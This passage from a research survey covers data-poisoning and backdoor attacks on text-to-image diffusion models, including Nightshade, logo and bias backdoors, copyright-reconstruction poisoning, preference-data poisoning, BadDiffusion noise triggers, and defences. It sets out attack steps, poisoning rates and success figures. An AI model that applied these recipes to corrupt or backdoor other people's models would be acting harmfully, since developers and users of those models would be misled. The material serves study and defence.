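Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a tool for artists. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, and some AI companies offer opt-out lists, but both work only if the company scraping the images chooses to comply. An artist can rarely prove that a company ignored such a request, and has little power to punish it. Poisoned images would penalize companies that ignore these requests. The developers say their goal is "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", in remarks quoted by MediaNama (2024). According to The Week's *Nightshade*, Ben Zhao, one of the developers, compared the tool to putting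 hot sauce in a lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge.

Nightshade could deter developers from using unlicensed images without destroying any model, provided they believe the images might be poisoned and find that checking or repairing them costs more than licensing clean ones or doing without. A developer that trains only on licensed images avoids this cost. Shan and colleagues also suggest that owners of well-known characters could poison images of those characters. Poisoning is easier in this case because few other images are labelled with the same name.

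Most objections concern how easily the poison can be removed. *LightShed*, a detection and cleaning tool, recognises Nightshade images almost without error, and the University of Cambridge, where some of its developers work, says it makes the images usable for training again. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that ordinary image-editing models can strip such protections. John Bambenek, a threat researcher at the security firm Netenrich, called the protection of intellectual property a "game of whack-a-mole" in AI Business' *The Insidious Way Artists Can Thwart AI Training on Their Art*. According to MediaNama, the Nightshade developers themselves warn that the tool is unlikely to remain effective in the long term, and that its changes are easier to see on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

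Detecting poisoned images would not by itself defeat Nightshade's deterrent effect. HubSpot's *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon*, a company blog post, reasonably argues that a developer who can recognise poisoned images may find it cheaper to skip them than to clean them. Nightshade would then work as a "do not scrape" label that companies respect out of self-interest. Cheap, reliable cleaning is a greater threat, because it gives the developer a usable picture even though the artist has accepted a slightly degraded one to prevent that. An artist can't strengthen the protection on images a company has already downloaded, but the company can apply later cleaning tools to all of them.

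Deterrence also has a collective-action problem. One illustrator with 200 pictures online has almost no effect on "dog" in a dataset of 600 million, and gains nothing unless thousands of others poison the same concept in the same direction. If they succeed, they also harm people who scraped nothing, such as users of an open model or a small laboratory that fine-tunes on a public dataset. The method works equally well for a vandal, or for a company that wants to spoil a competitor's product. HubSpot's post also raises the question of whether deliberately damaging someone else's model is legal.

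## Experiments that plant logos, copyrighted images and triggers through data alone

Some attackers want a model to produce a particular image, rather than to corrupt its output for a particular word. A company might want its logo in other people's images, and a copyright owner might want a generator to reproduce a protected picture so that they can sue the developer. As with Nightshade, researchers have tried to do this by adding training data, without changing the training code. However, nearly all of them fine-tuned an existing model on a fairly small dataset, and the attacker often supplied a large part of it.

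### A logo in ordinary pictures

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. When they then prompted the model for ordinary scenes, such as a campfire, the toy appeared in all the pictures. This happens because the training loss measures how well the network predicts the noise over the whole image. If the toy is in every training image whatever the caption, the error is lowest when the network always draws it.

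A toy is easy to notice, so they automated the insertion of small logos. They first fine-tune a copy of SDXL until it can draw the logo. To find a natural place for the logo in a picture, the program adds a little noise and denoises the picture with a prompt that includes the logo, repeating until a detector finds it, such as on a backpack. The program then returns to the original picture, redraws only that area in the picture's style, and sharpens the details, leaving the caption unchanged.

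The main tests used eight invented logos and two datasets, one of high-quality Midjourney images and one of tarot cards used to teach a style. When every training image carried the logo, it appeared in 45% of the images SDXL generated after training on the Midjourney set and 40% after training on the tarot set. With half of the images poisoned, the rates were 26% and 21%, and with a quarter they were 11% and 14%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX also reproduced the logos, at rates between 24% and 45%. Ordinary quality barely changed, with the CLIP alignment score going from 0.314 to 0.313.

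Human reviewers and GPT-4o rejected few of the poisoned training images but easily caught logos pasted in at random. Repetition is the attack's weak point, because GPT-4o could spot the recurring logo when shown several images together. Jang and colleagues did not develop this check into an efficient filter.

The logo also appeared in images from a second model trained on the first model's output. In four trials, the first model produced the logo in 51%, 48%, 43% and 18% of its images, and the second produced it in 43%, 41%, 35% and 7%.

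### Features tied to ordinary words

The attacker needs much less poisoned data if the logo only has to appear with a certain word. When Jang and colleagues put logos only on backpacks, poisoning 5% of the dataset gave a 49% success rate, and poisoning 1% gave 9%. Adding "4K, high quality" to the captions of the logo images worked about as well, with a 46% success rate when 5% of the dataset was poisoned. Many users type that phrase out of habit and would trigger the logo without knowing it.

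As with Nightshade, the poisoned images compete only with clean images that share the word. Classifier-free guidance probably also strengthens the attack, because it amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. This magnifies a logo tied to "backpack", while a logo that appears regardless of the prompt largely cancels out.

*Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of ordinary words as triggers. In one case, a prompt containing both "president" and "writing" is meant to produce a bald president in a red tie. The attacker uses GPT-4 to write prompts for such scenes and Midjourney to generate the images, then removes any mention of the baldness and the tie from the captions. The captions still describe the images accurately, so about 80% of the pairs pass the CLIP filter that LAION used. The attacker also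 adds clean images whose captions contain only one of the two words, which teaches the model to respond to the combination.

With 400 poisoned pairs, the bald president appeared in 65% of SDXL's images for varied prompts containing both words, compared with 12% for a clean model. On Stable Diffusion 2, the share of images showing a dark-skinned doctor for prompts with "doctor" and "reading" rose from 18% to 81%. Some gains were smaller, such as the rise from 44% to 69% in SDXL images showing an old person for "Chinese" and "eating". CLIP alignment hardly changed. These percentages are more informative than the average of about 94% that Naseh and colleagues obtained by repeating one fixed prompt per goal.

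The combination was not always as selective as intended. For "professor" and "cinematic", the target was a female professor, and one of the words alone produced the bias in 49% of images, up from 15%. A tester who tries single words might therefore notice the bias, but many of these outputs, such as a picture of a female professor, look normal individually.

The material for one attack cost $13 to $18. When Naseh and colleagues mixed the 400 poisoned pairs into 200,000 images (0.2%), the bias remained well above the clean model's level. Further training on up to 50,000 clean images weakened the bias but did not remove it. Duan and colleagues later used the method as a baseline on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the chosen feature appeared in 53% to 97% of images. The method did better than their version of Nightshade on every goal.

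### Rebuilding a copyrighted picture

In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) built SilentBadDiffusion, an attack designed to make a model reproduce a copyrighted picture even if the developer has removed every copy of it from the training data. The attacker owns the copyright and wants evidence for a lawsuit.

A vision-language model lists the main parts of the protected picture, about five on average, and gives each a short phrase such as "red eyes". Segmentation software cuts the parts out. For each part, GPT-4 writes several captions that include the part's phrase, and an image generator paints a new scene around the part to match each caption. The attacker discards any result that looks too much like the original. After a victim trains a model on these images, the attacker enters a prompt that lists all the phrases, and the model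 puts the parts back together.

An output counted as a copy if its similarity to the original, as measured by the copy-detection model SSCD, was above 0.5. This isn't a legal test. A pair of images from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI scored 0.47, so it would not have counted as a copy even though Getty relied on it.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 100 epochs in two scenarios. One used a Pokémon picture as the target and other Pokémon pictures as clean data, and the other used a Midjourney image as the target and LAION images as clean data. At a poisoning rate of 5%, copies of the target made up 9% of the outputs in the Pokémon scenario and 17% in the Midjourney scenario. These shares rose to 33% and 48% at a poisoning rate of 10%, and to 37% and 55% at 15%. On normal prompts, FID and CLIP scores were similar to those of models fine-tuned on clean data.

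Larger datasets weakened the attack considerably. The number of poisoned images here is always 118 on average.

| Clean images | Poisoning rate | Outputs that copy the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.3% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

When the clean data grew twelvefold, the success rate fell about 22-fold, so a constant number of samples was not enough here. A 1.1% success rate could still be enough for a would-be litigant, since one copy in about 90 attempts may serve as evidence. That rate is an average over 20 target images, some of which may never have appeared in the outputs. With six poisoned images among 10,000 clean ones, the model produced no copies.

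The paper's title refers to a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion at a 10% poisoning rate. For Midjourney targets, the copying rate was 18% in version 1.1, 33% in 1.2, 45% in 1.3, 48% in 1.4 and 45% in 1.5. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to differences in composition, the ability to combine several things from a prompt in one picture. A weak model may learn each part but fail to assemble them. The researchers note that a separate evaluation had also rated version 1.5 slightly below 1.4.

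A further experiment supports the explanation. It added unprotected pictures, cut up in the same way, to the training data as examples of how parts combine, which raised the copying rate for Pokémon from 33% to as much as 66%. Still, the five model versions share one architecture and differ mainly in how long they trained, so the trend may not extend to newer designs. *CopyrightShield* (2024) puts more weight on memorisation, attributing the copying to overfitting in which cross-attention ties the poisoned captions to image features and their positions.

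Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, repeated the attack at a 10% poisoning rate and obtained lower copying rates, 15% instead of 33% for Pokémon and 30% instead of 48% for Midjourney. They averaged over ten targets and used different clean data for Midjourney, which may explain part of the gap. Placing two parts of the target in each poisoned image raised the copying rate from 15% to 84% with 59 poisoned images and 500 clean ones. The same variant reached only 68% with all 118 images, however, so the measurements must be quite noisy.

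Yang and colleagues also found that many pictures make poor targets. In collections of emoji, *Naruto* characters and birds, most images had parts that were hard to hide or hard for the model to reproduce. An attacker with a large catalogue can choose a suitable picture, but an artist with one famous work may not be able to use the method.

The captions are a more serious obstacle. An attacker can buy an expired web address and serve a new image from it, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers may already have downloaded the captions. The attack also depends on pairing particular phrases with particular image parts, and automatic recaptioning would probably change many of those phrases.

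### Patches, wrong labels and other languages

BadNets, the classic backdoor attack on image classifiers, adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a wrong label. The classifier then assigns that label to anything with the patch. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, tried the same method on image generators. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They added a black-and-white square to 10% of the photographs, taken from classes other than garbage trucks, such as churches and parachutes, and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck".

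When prompted for a garbage truck, the model drew the wrong object with the square in 54.0% of cases, much like the poisoned examples. In another 19.4%, it drew a garbage truck with the square on it. No genuine garbage truck in the training data had the square, so the network must have linked the square to the caption separately from the object. About 26% of the pictures were normal. Prompts for other classes were unaffected, with an FID of 22.88 compared with 22.91 for a clean model.

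At a poisoning rate of 1%, most faulty images showed the right object with the square. At higher rates, the most common fault was showing the wrong object. This method had a weaker effect in a later benchmark of backdoor attacks.

The square can trigger a classifier because classifiers take images as input, but a generator's user types only a prompt, so the words "garbage truck" set off the fault. Anyone who uses those words will see it, which makes the result closer to a corrupted concept than to a hidden backdoor.

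The overall poisoning rate of 10% also understates the attacker's influence. Pan and colleagues ran the experiment on Caltech15 too, which has 15 classes of 200 images. There, a 10% rate meant 300 poisoned images captioned as binoculars and 200 real pictures of binoculars, so 60% of the examples for the word were false. For garbage trucks in ImageNette, the share was 49.6%.

The square appeared on 49.6% of the training images with the garbage truck caption and on 73.4% of the generated ones. Guidance seems to account for much of this increase. The square appeared in 54.6% of outputs at the lowest guidance setting and in 77.7% at the highest.

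Pan and colleagues realised that a defender could exploit this amplification by training a generator on a suspect dataset and running an existing poison detector on the generated pictures. They measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. When 5% of ImageNette was poisoned with a faint cartoon pattern as the trigger, the STRIP detector's score rose from 0.873 on the training data to 0.990 on the generated pictures. Other gains were tiny, such as 0.795 to 0.796 for another detector on Caltech15. A defender who finds a suspicious generated image also learns only that the dataset contains poison, and must still find the poisoned files.

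Generated pictures can also replace the poisoned ones for training a classifier. At 1% poison, the objects in the generator's patched pictures mostly matched their captions again. The patch attack succeeded 88% of the time against a classifier trained on the poisoned ImageNette images, but only 1% of the time against one trained on the generator's pictures. Training on the generated pictures also lowered ordinary accuracy from 99.5% to 97.1%. At 5% poison, the attack still succeeded 52% of the time.

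Mislabelled data can do more damage in languages that the attacker never used. In *Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks*, Kakebayashi and Mori (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL on 100,000 clean pairs and up to 1,000 poisoned pairs whose English captions swapped dogs for cats, aeroplanes for cars, cats for horses and pandas for sheep. They then prompted the models in ten languages. On Stable Diffusion 2, the attack succeeded less often in English than in any of the other nine languages. In Indonesian and Japanese, 250 poisoned pairs were enough for a success rate above 50%. On SDXL, Spanish and Portuguese were closer to English, but Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish remained much more vulnerable.

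A language's distance from English predicted the damage, with a correlation of 0.86, while the amount of training data in that language did not. However, nine languages are a small sample. The repair experiment is stronger evidence that the text encoder is responsible. After Kakebayashi and Mori fine-tuned only the encoder on a million Indonesian samples, the success rate with 100 poisoned pairs fell from 29.8% to 0.8%, the same as in English. Fine-tuning the image network instead left it at 15.6%. A developer who tests a model only in English could therefore miss a fault that affects Japanese users.

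### Poisoned preferences

Preference tuning starts with people who compare two images for the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model, a network that scores images, then learns from these choices by minimising

L = −log σ(r(p, x_w) − r(p, x_l))

where p is the prompt, x_w the preferred image, x_l the rejected one, r the score, and σ a function that turns the gap between the scores into a probability. With no gap, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With a gap of 2, σ is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore raises the score of whatever the preferred images have in common.

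Duan and colleagues designed BadReward, an attack on this stage in which honest annotators choose the labels. To make generated CEOs bald, the attacker generates a good picture and a poorer picture of a CEO with hair, plus a picture of a bald CEO. The attacker then changes each pixel of the good picture by at most 8 steps out of 255, until an image encoder gives it features close to those of the bald CEO. Annotators compare the two pictures of CEOs with hair and prefer the good one. Because the reward model receives the encoder's features, it learns to give baldness a high score.

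The researchers tested six attack goals with 2% poisoned data in a set of 44,900 human comparisons. Poisoned reward models gave the higher score to the image with the target feature in 88% to 100% of test pairs. The researchers then tuned SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using direct preference optimisation (DPO) and GRPO. In DPO, the generator learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the generator produces a group of images, the reward model scores them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

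On SDXL, the target feature appeared in 52% to 97% of images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it appeared in 41% to 97% of images for five of the six goals. The sixth, a flat anime style for cats, appeared in only 16% with DPO and 2% with GRPO. The clean model had produced no such cats in 256 attempts, and reinforcement learning can only reward images that the model already produces occasionally, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. On normal prompts, CLIP and human-preference scores stayed within 0.6% of their earlier values.

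In a small blind study, annotators preferred the doctored image in 92% of 120 pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as odd. None of the six statistical detectors that Duan and colleagues tried caught even 7% of the poison at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of clean pairs. A related attack in *DPOison-VL* (2026) hides similar pixel changes in preference data for models that answer questions about images in text.

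It is doubtful that an attacker would have the necessary access. The attack assumes that an outsider can submit image pairs to the annotation process and knows which encoder the developer uses, and Duan and colleagues say they cannot verify the first assumption. Some developers also use AI judges instead of people, which the experiments did not cover. A 2% share of Duan and colleagues' dataset is about 900 pairs. The same share of Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of more than 851,000 comparisons described in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), would be about 17,000.

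### How much of the data the attacker supplies

| Experiment | What the attacker must do | Poison in the training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, no trigger | Publish most or all of a dataset | 25% to 100% | Logo in 11% to 45% of images |
| Jang and colleagues, backpacks | Add images with logos | 1% to 25% | Logo in 9% to 79% of images |
| Pan and colleagues, ImageNette | Add patches and false captions | 10% | 73% faulty images |
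| Wang and colleagues, Midjourney | Add images with chosen captions | 0.2% to 15% | 1% to 55% copies |
| Naseh and colleagues, largest set | Add images with chosen captions | 0.2% | Bias well above the clean level |
| Kakebayashi and Mori, Stable Diffusion 2 | Add false captions | About 0.25% | Over 50% in Indonesian and Japanese |
| Duan and colleagues, preferences | Submit pairs and know the encoder | 2% | 2% to 97% |

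An attacker who posts pictures and waits for a crawler cannot make poisoned images 25% or more of a training set. That share is quite realistic for an attacker who publishes a whole dataset, since hobbyists often download a ready-made collection to teach a model one style. The attacker controls everything in such a dataset, and the attack's success depends on whether people want the dataset and how closely they inspect it. The logo experiments fit this situation well but provide little evidence about web-scale training.

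The results at 0.2% to 0.25% matter more for an outsider. They suggest that steering a feature the model can already draw, such as baldness or skin colour, takes less poisoned data than making it reproduce one exact picture. The language experiment also used a low share of it, but its mismatched captions would have to get past filters that the researchers did not apply.

Some of these attacks look easier than they would be in training runs that repeat each image fewer times. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, and at a 10% poisoning rate the first copy of a Midjourney picture appeared after 36 epochs on average. When a quarter of the images were poisoned with logos, the first logo appeared after 28 epochs on the Midjourney set and 82 on the tarot set. Someone fine-tuning on a few hundred pictures may well train for that long. A developer who makes only a few passes over a very large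 dataset gives the model far fewer chances to memorise a poisoned image.

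## Theory of why poisoned pairs damage a model

The training loss explains why a poisoned model draws a cat for "dog". It is harder to explain why a model with enough poisoned words also fails on words that nobody attacked, as SDXL did in the Nightshade experiments. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* attributes the spread of damage to similarity between concepts, but similarity cannot explain failures on unrelated words. Shan and colleagues guessed that mismatched pairs corrupt the cross-attention layers, and Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) developed this guess into a mathematical model and tested it in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

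### What the attention maps show

Ding and colleagues first examined cross-attention maps, which show the parts of a generated image that the model's cross-attention layers link to a given word. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 pairs, 200 of which taught it to associate "bird" with chandeliers. When prompted for a bird, the model drew a chandelier, and the map for "bird" showed the chandelier's outline, so poisoning one concept had produced a clear but false link. A model poisoned only on "fish" still drew birds correctly, and its map for "bird" showed the bird's outline.

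They then poisoned between 100 and 500 concepts at once and prompted the models for a seashell and a balloon, which were far in meaning from every poisoned word. As the number of poisoned concepts grew, the maps turned into scattered noise and the pictures became incoherent. When a prompt named two objects, the maps for both looked nearly the same, which suggests that the layers could no longer distinguish the objects.

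These maps are imperfect evidence. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, point out that the text encoder mixes the words of a prompt before cross-attention receives them. In their example, an ordinary model with nothing wrong produced dim, blurry maps for "puppy" and "hat".

### Alignment Difficulty

Ding and colleagues replace cross-attention with the simpler problem of matching two graphs, each a set of points joined by weighted lines. Each point in the text graph is the embedding of a caption, and each line's weight measures the similarity between two captions. The image graph is built the same way from images. Training has to find the right image point for every text point, using the captioned training images as known matches.

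Alignment Difficulty, or AD, estimates how much a model would have to learn to fit those matches. For a training set T of N pairs, each with a picture x and a caption y,

AD(T) = (α/N)·Σ_i D_img:txt(x_i, y_i) + ((1−α)/N²)·Σ_(i,k) |D_img(x_i, x_k) − D_txt(y_i, y_k)|

The first sum, called feature AD, is the average distance between a picture and its own caption. The second, structure AD, compares every training pair with every other and adds up the cases where two pictures are much closer together, or much further apart, than their captions. Ding and colleagues compute the distances from CLIP embeddings, scale them to a range of 0 to 1, and set α to 0.8, which gives the first sum most of the weight.

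Suppose a dataset has ten pairs for each of four concepts, bird, car, hat and tree, so that N is 40. Let every distance be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The clean dataset has an AD of 0. An attacker replaces two bird pictures with cars and leaves the captions alone. Two of the 40 pairs are now mismatched, so feature AD is 0.05. Each replacement picture also differs from the 8 remaining bird pictures despite sharing their caption, and matches the 10 original car pictures despite having a different caption. That makes 36 conflicts, or 72 because the formula counts each in both directions, so structure AD is 72/1,600 = 0.045. The total is 0.8·0.05 + 0.2·0.045 = 0.049. If the attacker also replaces two hat pictures with trees, two car pictures with hats and two tree pictures with birds, AD keeps rising.

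| Poisoned concepts | False pairs | Feature AD | Structure AD | AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.192 |

The example also shows a weakness in AD, which mostly tracks the total amount of mismatched data. If all eight false pairs concerned birds, AD would be 0.184, almost as high as when they are spread over four concepts. Yet the theory is meant to explain why spreading the poison over many words does so much harm.

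### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorem guarantees only that some configuration of the poisoned data makes AD increase with the number of poisoned concepts, provided the clean samples of different concepts are well separated in both spaces. The proof uses the same all-or-nothing distances as the example above and a fixed number of false pairs per concept, so the total amount of poison also increases with the number of poisoned concepts.

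Ding and colleagues also estimate that poisoning a single concept raises AD by at most about α·ρ, where ρ is the poisoned share of the data. For a share of 1%, that is 0.008. They conjecture that a model can learn such a dataset as easily as a clean one, and so learns the false link without getting worse at other words.

Ding and colleagues' explanation of the general breakdown is also a conjecture. They suppose that once AD exceeds what any practical model can learn, the model maps each word to a weighted average of the conflicting images paired with it, which may not correspond to any meaningful picture. This is plausible because a squared-error loss favours averages when a network cannot separate the cases. But a diffusion model can usually handle a word with two meanings by sometimes drawing one and sometimes the other, so the argument depends on the model running out of capacity. The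 conjecture is hard to refute because the theory gives no threshold at which this happens, and Ding and colleagues warn against comparing AD values between different datasets.

### Tests on Stable Diffusion

In the main experiment, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs from LAION-Aesthetics, with 40 poisoned samples per concept. They tested each model on 1,000 common nouns, half of which they never poisoned. An image counted as usable if it passed one threshold for matching its prompt and another for visual appeal.

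| Poisoned concepts | Share of data | AD, dirty-label | Usable images, dirty-label | AD, clean-label | Usable images, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 88% | 0.441 | 88% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 58% | 0.446 | 66% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 42% | 0.453 | 55% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 36% | 0.465 | 47% |

The damage extended to words that nobody had attacked. With 500 dirty-label concepts, only 37% of images for poisoned words and 34% of images for other words matched their prompts. Poisoning 500 rarer nouns instead of the 500 most common ones did about the same harm. Poisoning just one concept, at 1% of the data, cut accuracy on that concept to 12%, but accuracy on other words stayed at 83% and AD barely moved. These results fit the first conjecture.

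A higher AD went with a worse model within each type of poison, but not between the two types. The clean-label dataset with 500 poisoned concepts had a slightly lower AD than the dirty-label one with 100, yet the model trained on it produced fewer usable images. One likely reason is that clean-label changes target the generator's image encoder, whereas Ding and colleagues measure distance with CLIP, which still places the altered image fairly near its caption. Structure AD also fell slightly as they poisoned more concepts, although in the proof it rises. They suggest that randomly chosen targets partly cancelled one another out. All of the increase in AD came from the average mismatch between images and captions, so the experiment provides little support for the graph-structure half of the theory.

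Ding and colleagues call 40 samples per concept a weak attack, but 500 such attacks make up 40% of the training data, so the experiment does not show whether the damage comes from the number of poisoned words or the amount of poison. Their test on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, provides limited evidence. With eight classes poisoned, about a third of the data was false, yet the model still drew the two clean classes correctly 87% of the time. Accuracy on clean classes was erratic (62% with two classes poisoned, down from 96% for a clean model), but it did not collapse as the poison increased. A large amount of false data is therefore not enough to break a model when there are few words to confuse.

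A large number of new associations is not enough to damage a model either. *Awakening the Hydra* describes a model that learned 500 false associations and still handled ordinary prompts almost as well as a clean model. Each association had its own rare trigger word, and the training procedure was designed to keep them separate. Damage seems to depend more on conflict between true and false pairs for the same ordinary words, across a varied vocabulary, than on either count alone.

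The breakdown occurred again on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on 5,000 images from 100 classes, and accuracy on unpoisoned classes fell from 74% to 57% with 50 classes poisoned and to 19% with all 100. The last drop is unsurprising because every image in the fine-tuning set had a false label.

### Training from scratch, and fragile image decoders

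A model trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs also deteriorated. Its share of usable images fell from 73% to 52% with 100 dirty-label concepts and to 48% with 500. It lost about a third of its usable images, while the fine-tuned model lost 60%. The damage levelled off after 250 concepts, which the theory does not predict.

Other versions of Stable Diffusion broke down sooner. With 100 poisoned concepts, the share of usable images fell from 89% to 18% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 88% to 50% for SDXL. Many images from version 2.1 were a single block of colour. Yet 85% of that model's images passed the CLIP threshold for matching their prompts, which is a good reason not to judge a damaged model by CLIP scores alone.

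Ding and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder is the cause. The developers of both versions had retrained parts of it on high-quality images, so its decoder may work poorly on the meaningless latents that a failing model produces. But the models also differ in other ways, including their text encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the decoder's effect. With 500 poisoned concepts, SDXL also did slightly better than version 1.5, producing 38% usable images against 36%.

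### Repairing a model that has broken down

Ding and colleagues considered three defences against clean-label poison. One is the usual CLIP filter for mismatched captions, but a threshold strict enough to remove half of the poison would also remove 21% of the clean data. Another discards pairs with a high training loss. They used each pair's contribution to AD as a stand-in for its loss and found that the structure part of that contribution had nearly the same distribution for poisoned and clean pairs, so this filter would add almost nothing to the CLIP filter.

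The remaining option was to continue training the broken model on clean data. This training started from the model with 500 clean-label concepts, which produced images that matched their prompts 57% of the time.

| Additional clean pairs | Images that match the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 70% |
| 20,000 | 72% |
| 30,000 | 73% |
| Model that was never poisoned | 90% |

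Most of the recovery came from the first 10,000 pairs. Ding and colleagues conclude that going back to the latest clean checkpoint is probably more efficient than repair. This is sensible advice for a company that updates a working model, and a general breakdown is at least easy to notice. But the developer still has to find the poison before training on the same data again, and someone who trained from scratch on poisoned data may have no clean checkpoint.

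### Poison and the noise level

AD treats each captioned picture as one unit, but a diffusion model trains on the same picture at many noise levels. Styborski and colleagues studied how this affects textual inversion, which teaches a model one new concept from a few pictures by adding a new word and training only that word's embedding. Here the poisoner is often an artist, and a defence against poisoning helps whoever wants to copy the pictures.

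Their explanation starts from the best possible guess at the noise. For a single latent value with mean μ and variance s², it is

E[ε | z_t] = √(1−ᾱ_t)·(z_t − √ᾱ_t·μ) / (ᾱ_t·s² + 1 − ᾱ_t)

At step 0, ᾱ_t is 1 and the best guess of the noise is zero whatever the input. The error is large, but changing the word's embedding cannot reduce it. At the last step, ᾱ_t is almost 0 and the network only has to return its input, so little error is left to learn from. With s² equal to 1, the average squared error is ᾱ_t, which under the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues is 0.90 at step 100 and 0.08 at step 500. Useful learning therefore happens mostly at low to middle noise levels, roughly the first 600 of 1,000 steps. Many poisons come from a program that searches for pixel changes that increase this loss, so their effect is also concentrated at those steps.

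Styborski and colleagues also found that poisoning shifts a model's learning away from the object. Training on clean pictures reduced the error mainly inside the object's outline, whereas training on poisoned pictures reduced it by the same proportion everywhere, because the pixel changes covered the whole picture.

Their defence, Safe-Zone Training, compresses the pictures as low-quality JPEGs to weaken the pixel changes, trains only on timesteps from 500 upwards, and computes the loss only on and near the object. They tested it against six poisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the scores below, higher values mean that the generated pictures more closely resemble the clean originals. The version that restricts timesteps but omits the JPEG compression and the limit on the loss trains on timesteps from 600 upwards.

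| Training method | Clean pictures | Poison that raises the loss (ADM+) | Poison aimed at the encoder | Average of six poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| High-noise steps only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| JPEG only | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| JPEG and high-noise steps | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Safe-Zone Training | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With the full defence, training on poisoned pictures worked as well as ordinary training on clean ones. Restricting the noise levels alone helped against ADM+, but it had almost no effect on average and made three of the other poisons more harmful. The restriction became useful once JPEG compression had weakened the pixel changes. Nightshade also targets the encoder, so the finding about noise levels may not help much against it.

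The effect also depends on the model. In further tests by Styborski and colleagues, poison computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 hardly affected SDXL, which scored an average of 0.33 on poisoned pictures and 0.35 on clean ones. A rectified-flow version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained vulnerable, with its score falling from 0.21 on clean pictures to 0.08 on poisoned ones, though it learned poorly even from the clean pictures. For models that predict the clean image instead of the noise, the pattern reverses, and returning the input is the trivial answer at the lowest noise level.

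### Assumptions that newer models may not meet

Ding and colleagues assume that the image and text encoders stay fixed, so poisoned data changes only the links between the two embedding spaces. This holds for ordinary training of Stable Diffusion. Their theory does not cover training an encoder on the same poisoned data, which could change distances in those spaces. It also does not cover further training of an already poisoned model, as in their own repair experiment.

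The theory also assumes that text influences the image through separate cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3.5 instead processes text and image tokens together in shared attention layers. Duan and colleagues steered that model with Nightshade-style poison, so individual concepts can be corrupted without separate cross-attention. It is less clear whether such models also suffer a general breakdown, because Ding and colleagues tested only older designs. The formula for AD contains nothing specific to cross-attention, so the reasoning could also apply to shared layers, but this lack of architectural detail means the formula cannot predict how much poison a particular architecture would tolerate.

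## Experiments that hide a trigger in the starting noise

An attacker who runs the training, instead of only supplying data, can also change the process that turns images into noise and then publish the finished weights. Truong, Dang and Le (2024) point out in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* that open platforms such as Hugging Face make it easier to spread these altered models.

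Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced BadDiffusion, an early attack of this type. They assume that the victim downloads a model, measures its FID, and keeps it if the score is as good as the publisher claims. This test uses ordinary random noise, so it cannot reveal a backdoor that responds only to noise containing a particular pattern.

### How BadDiffusion works

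In ordinary training, every image fades into noise centred on 0, which is mid-grey. BadDiffusion adds a second forward process for the attacker's target image y, which fades into noise centred on another picture, r:

x′_t = √ᾱ_t·y + (1−√ᾱ_t)·r + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

The picture r is a clean training image stamped with the trigger, such as a grey box or a pair of glasses. The weights on y and r add up to 1, so r appears as y fades. A network that learns to reverse this process will turn noise centred on the trigger into the target.

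A pixel that is white in the target (y = 1) and black in the trigger picture (r = −1) has a mean of 0.5·1 + 0.5·(−1) = 0 when √ᾱ_t is 0.5, around step 370 of the standard 1,000-step schedule. As more noise goes in, the mean approaches −1.

| Step t | √ᾱ_t | Mean of the pixel, ordinary process | Mean of the pixel, BadDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.947 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
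| About 370 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 0.280 | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

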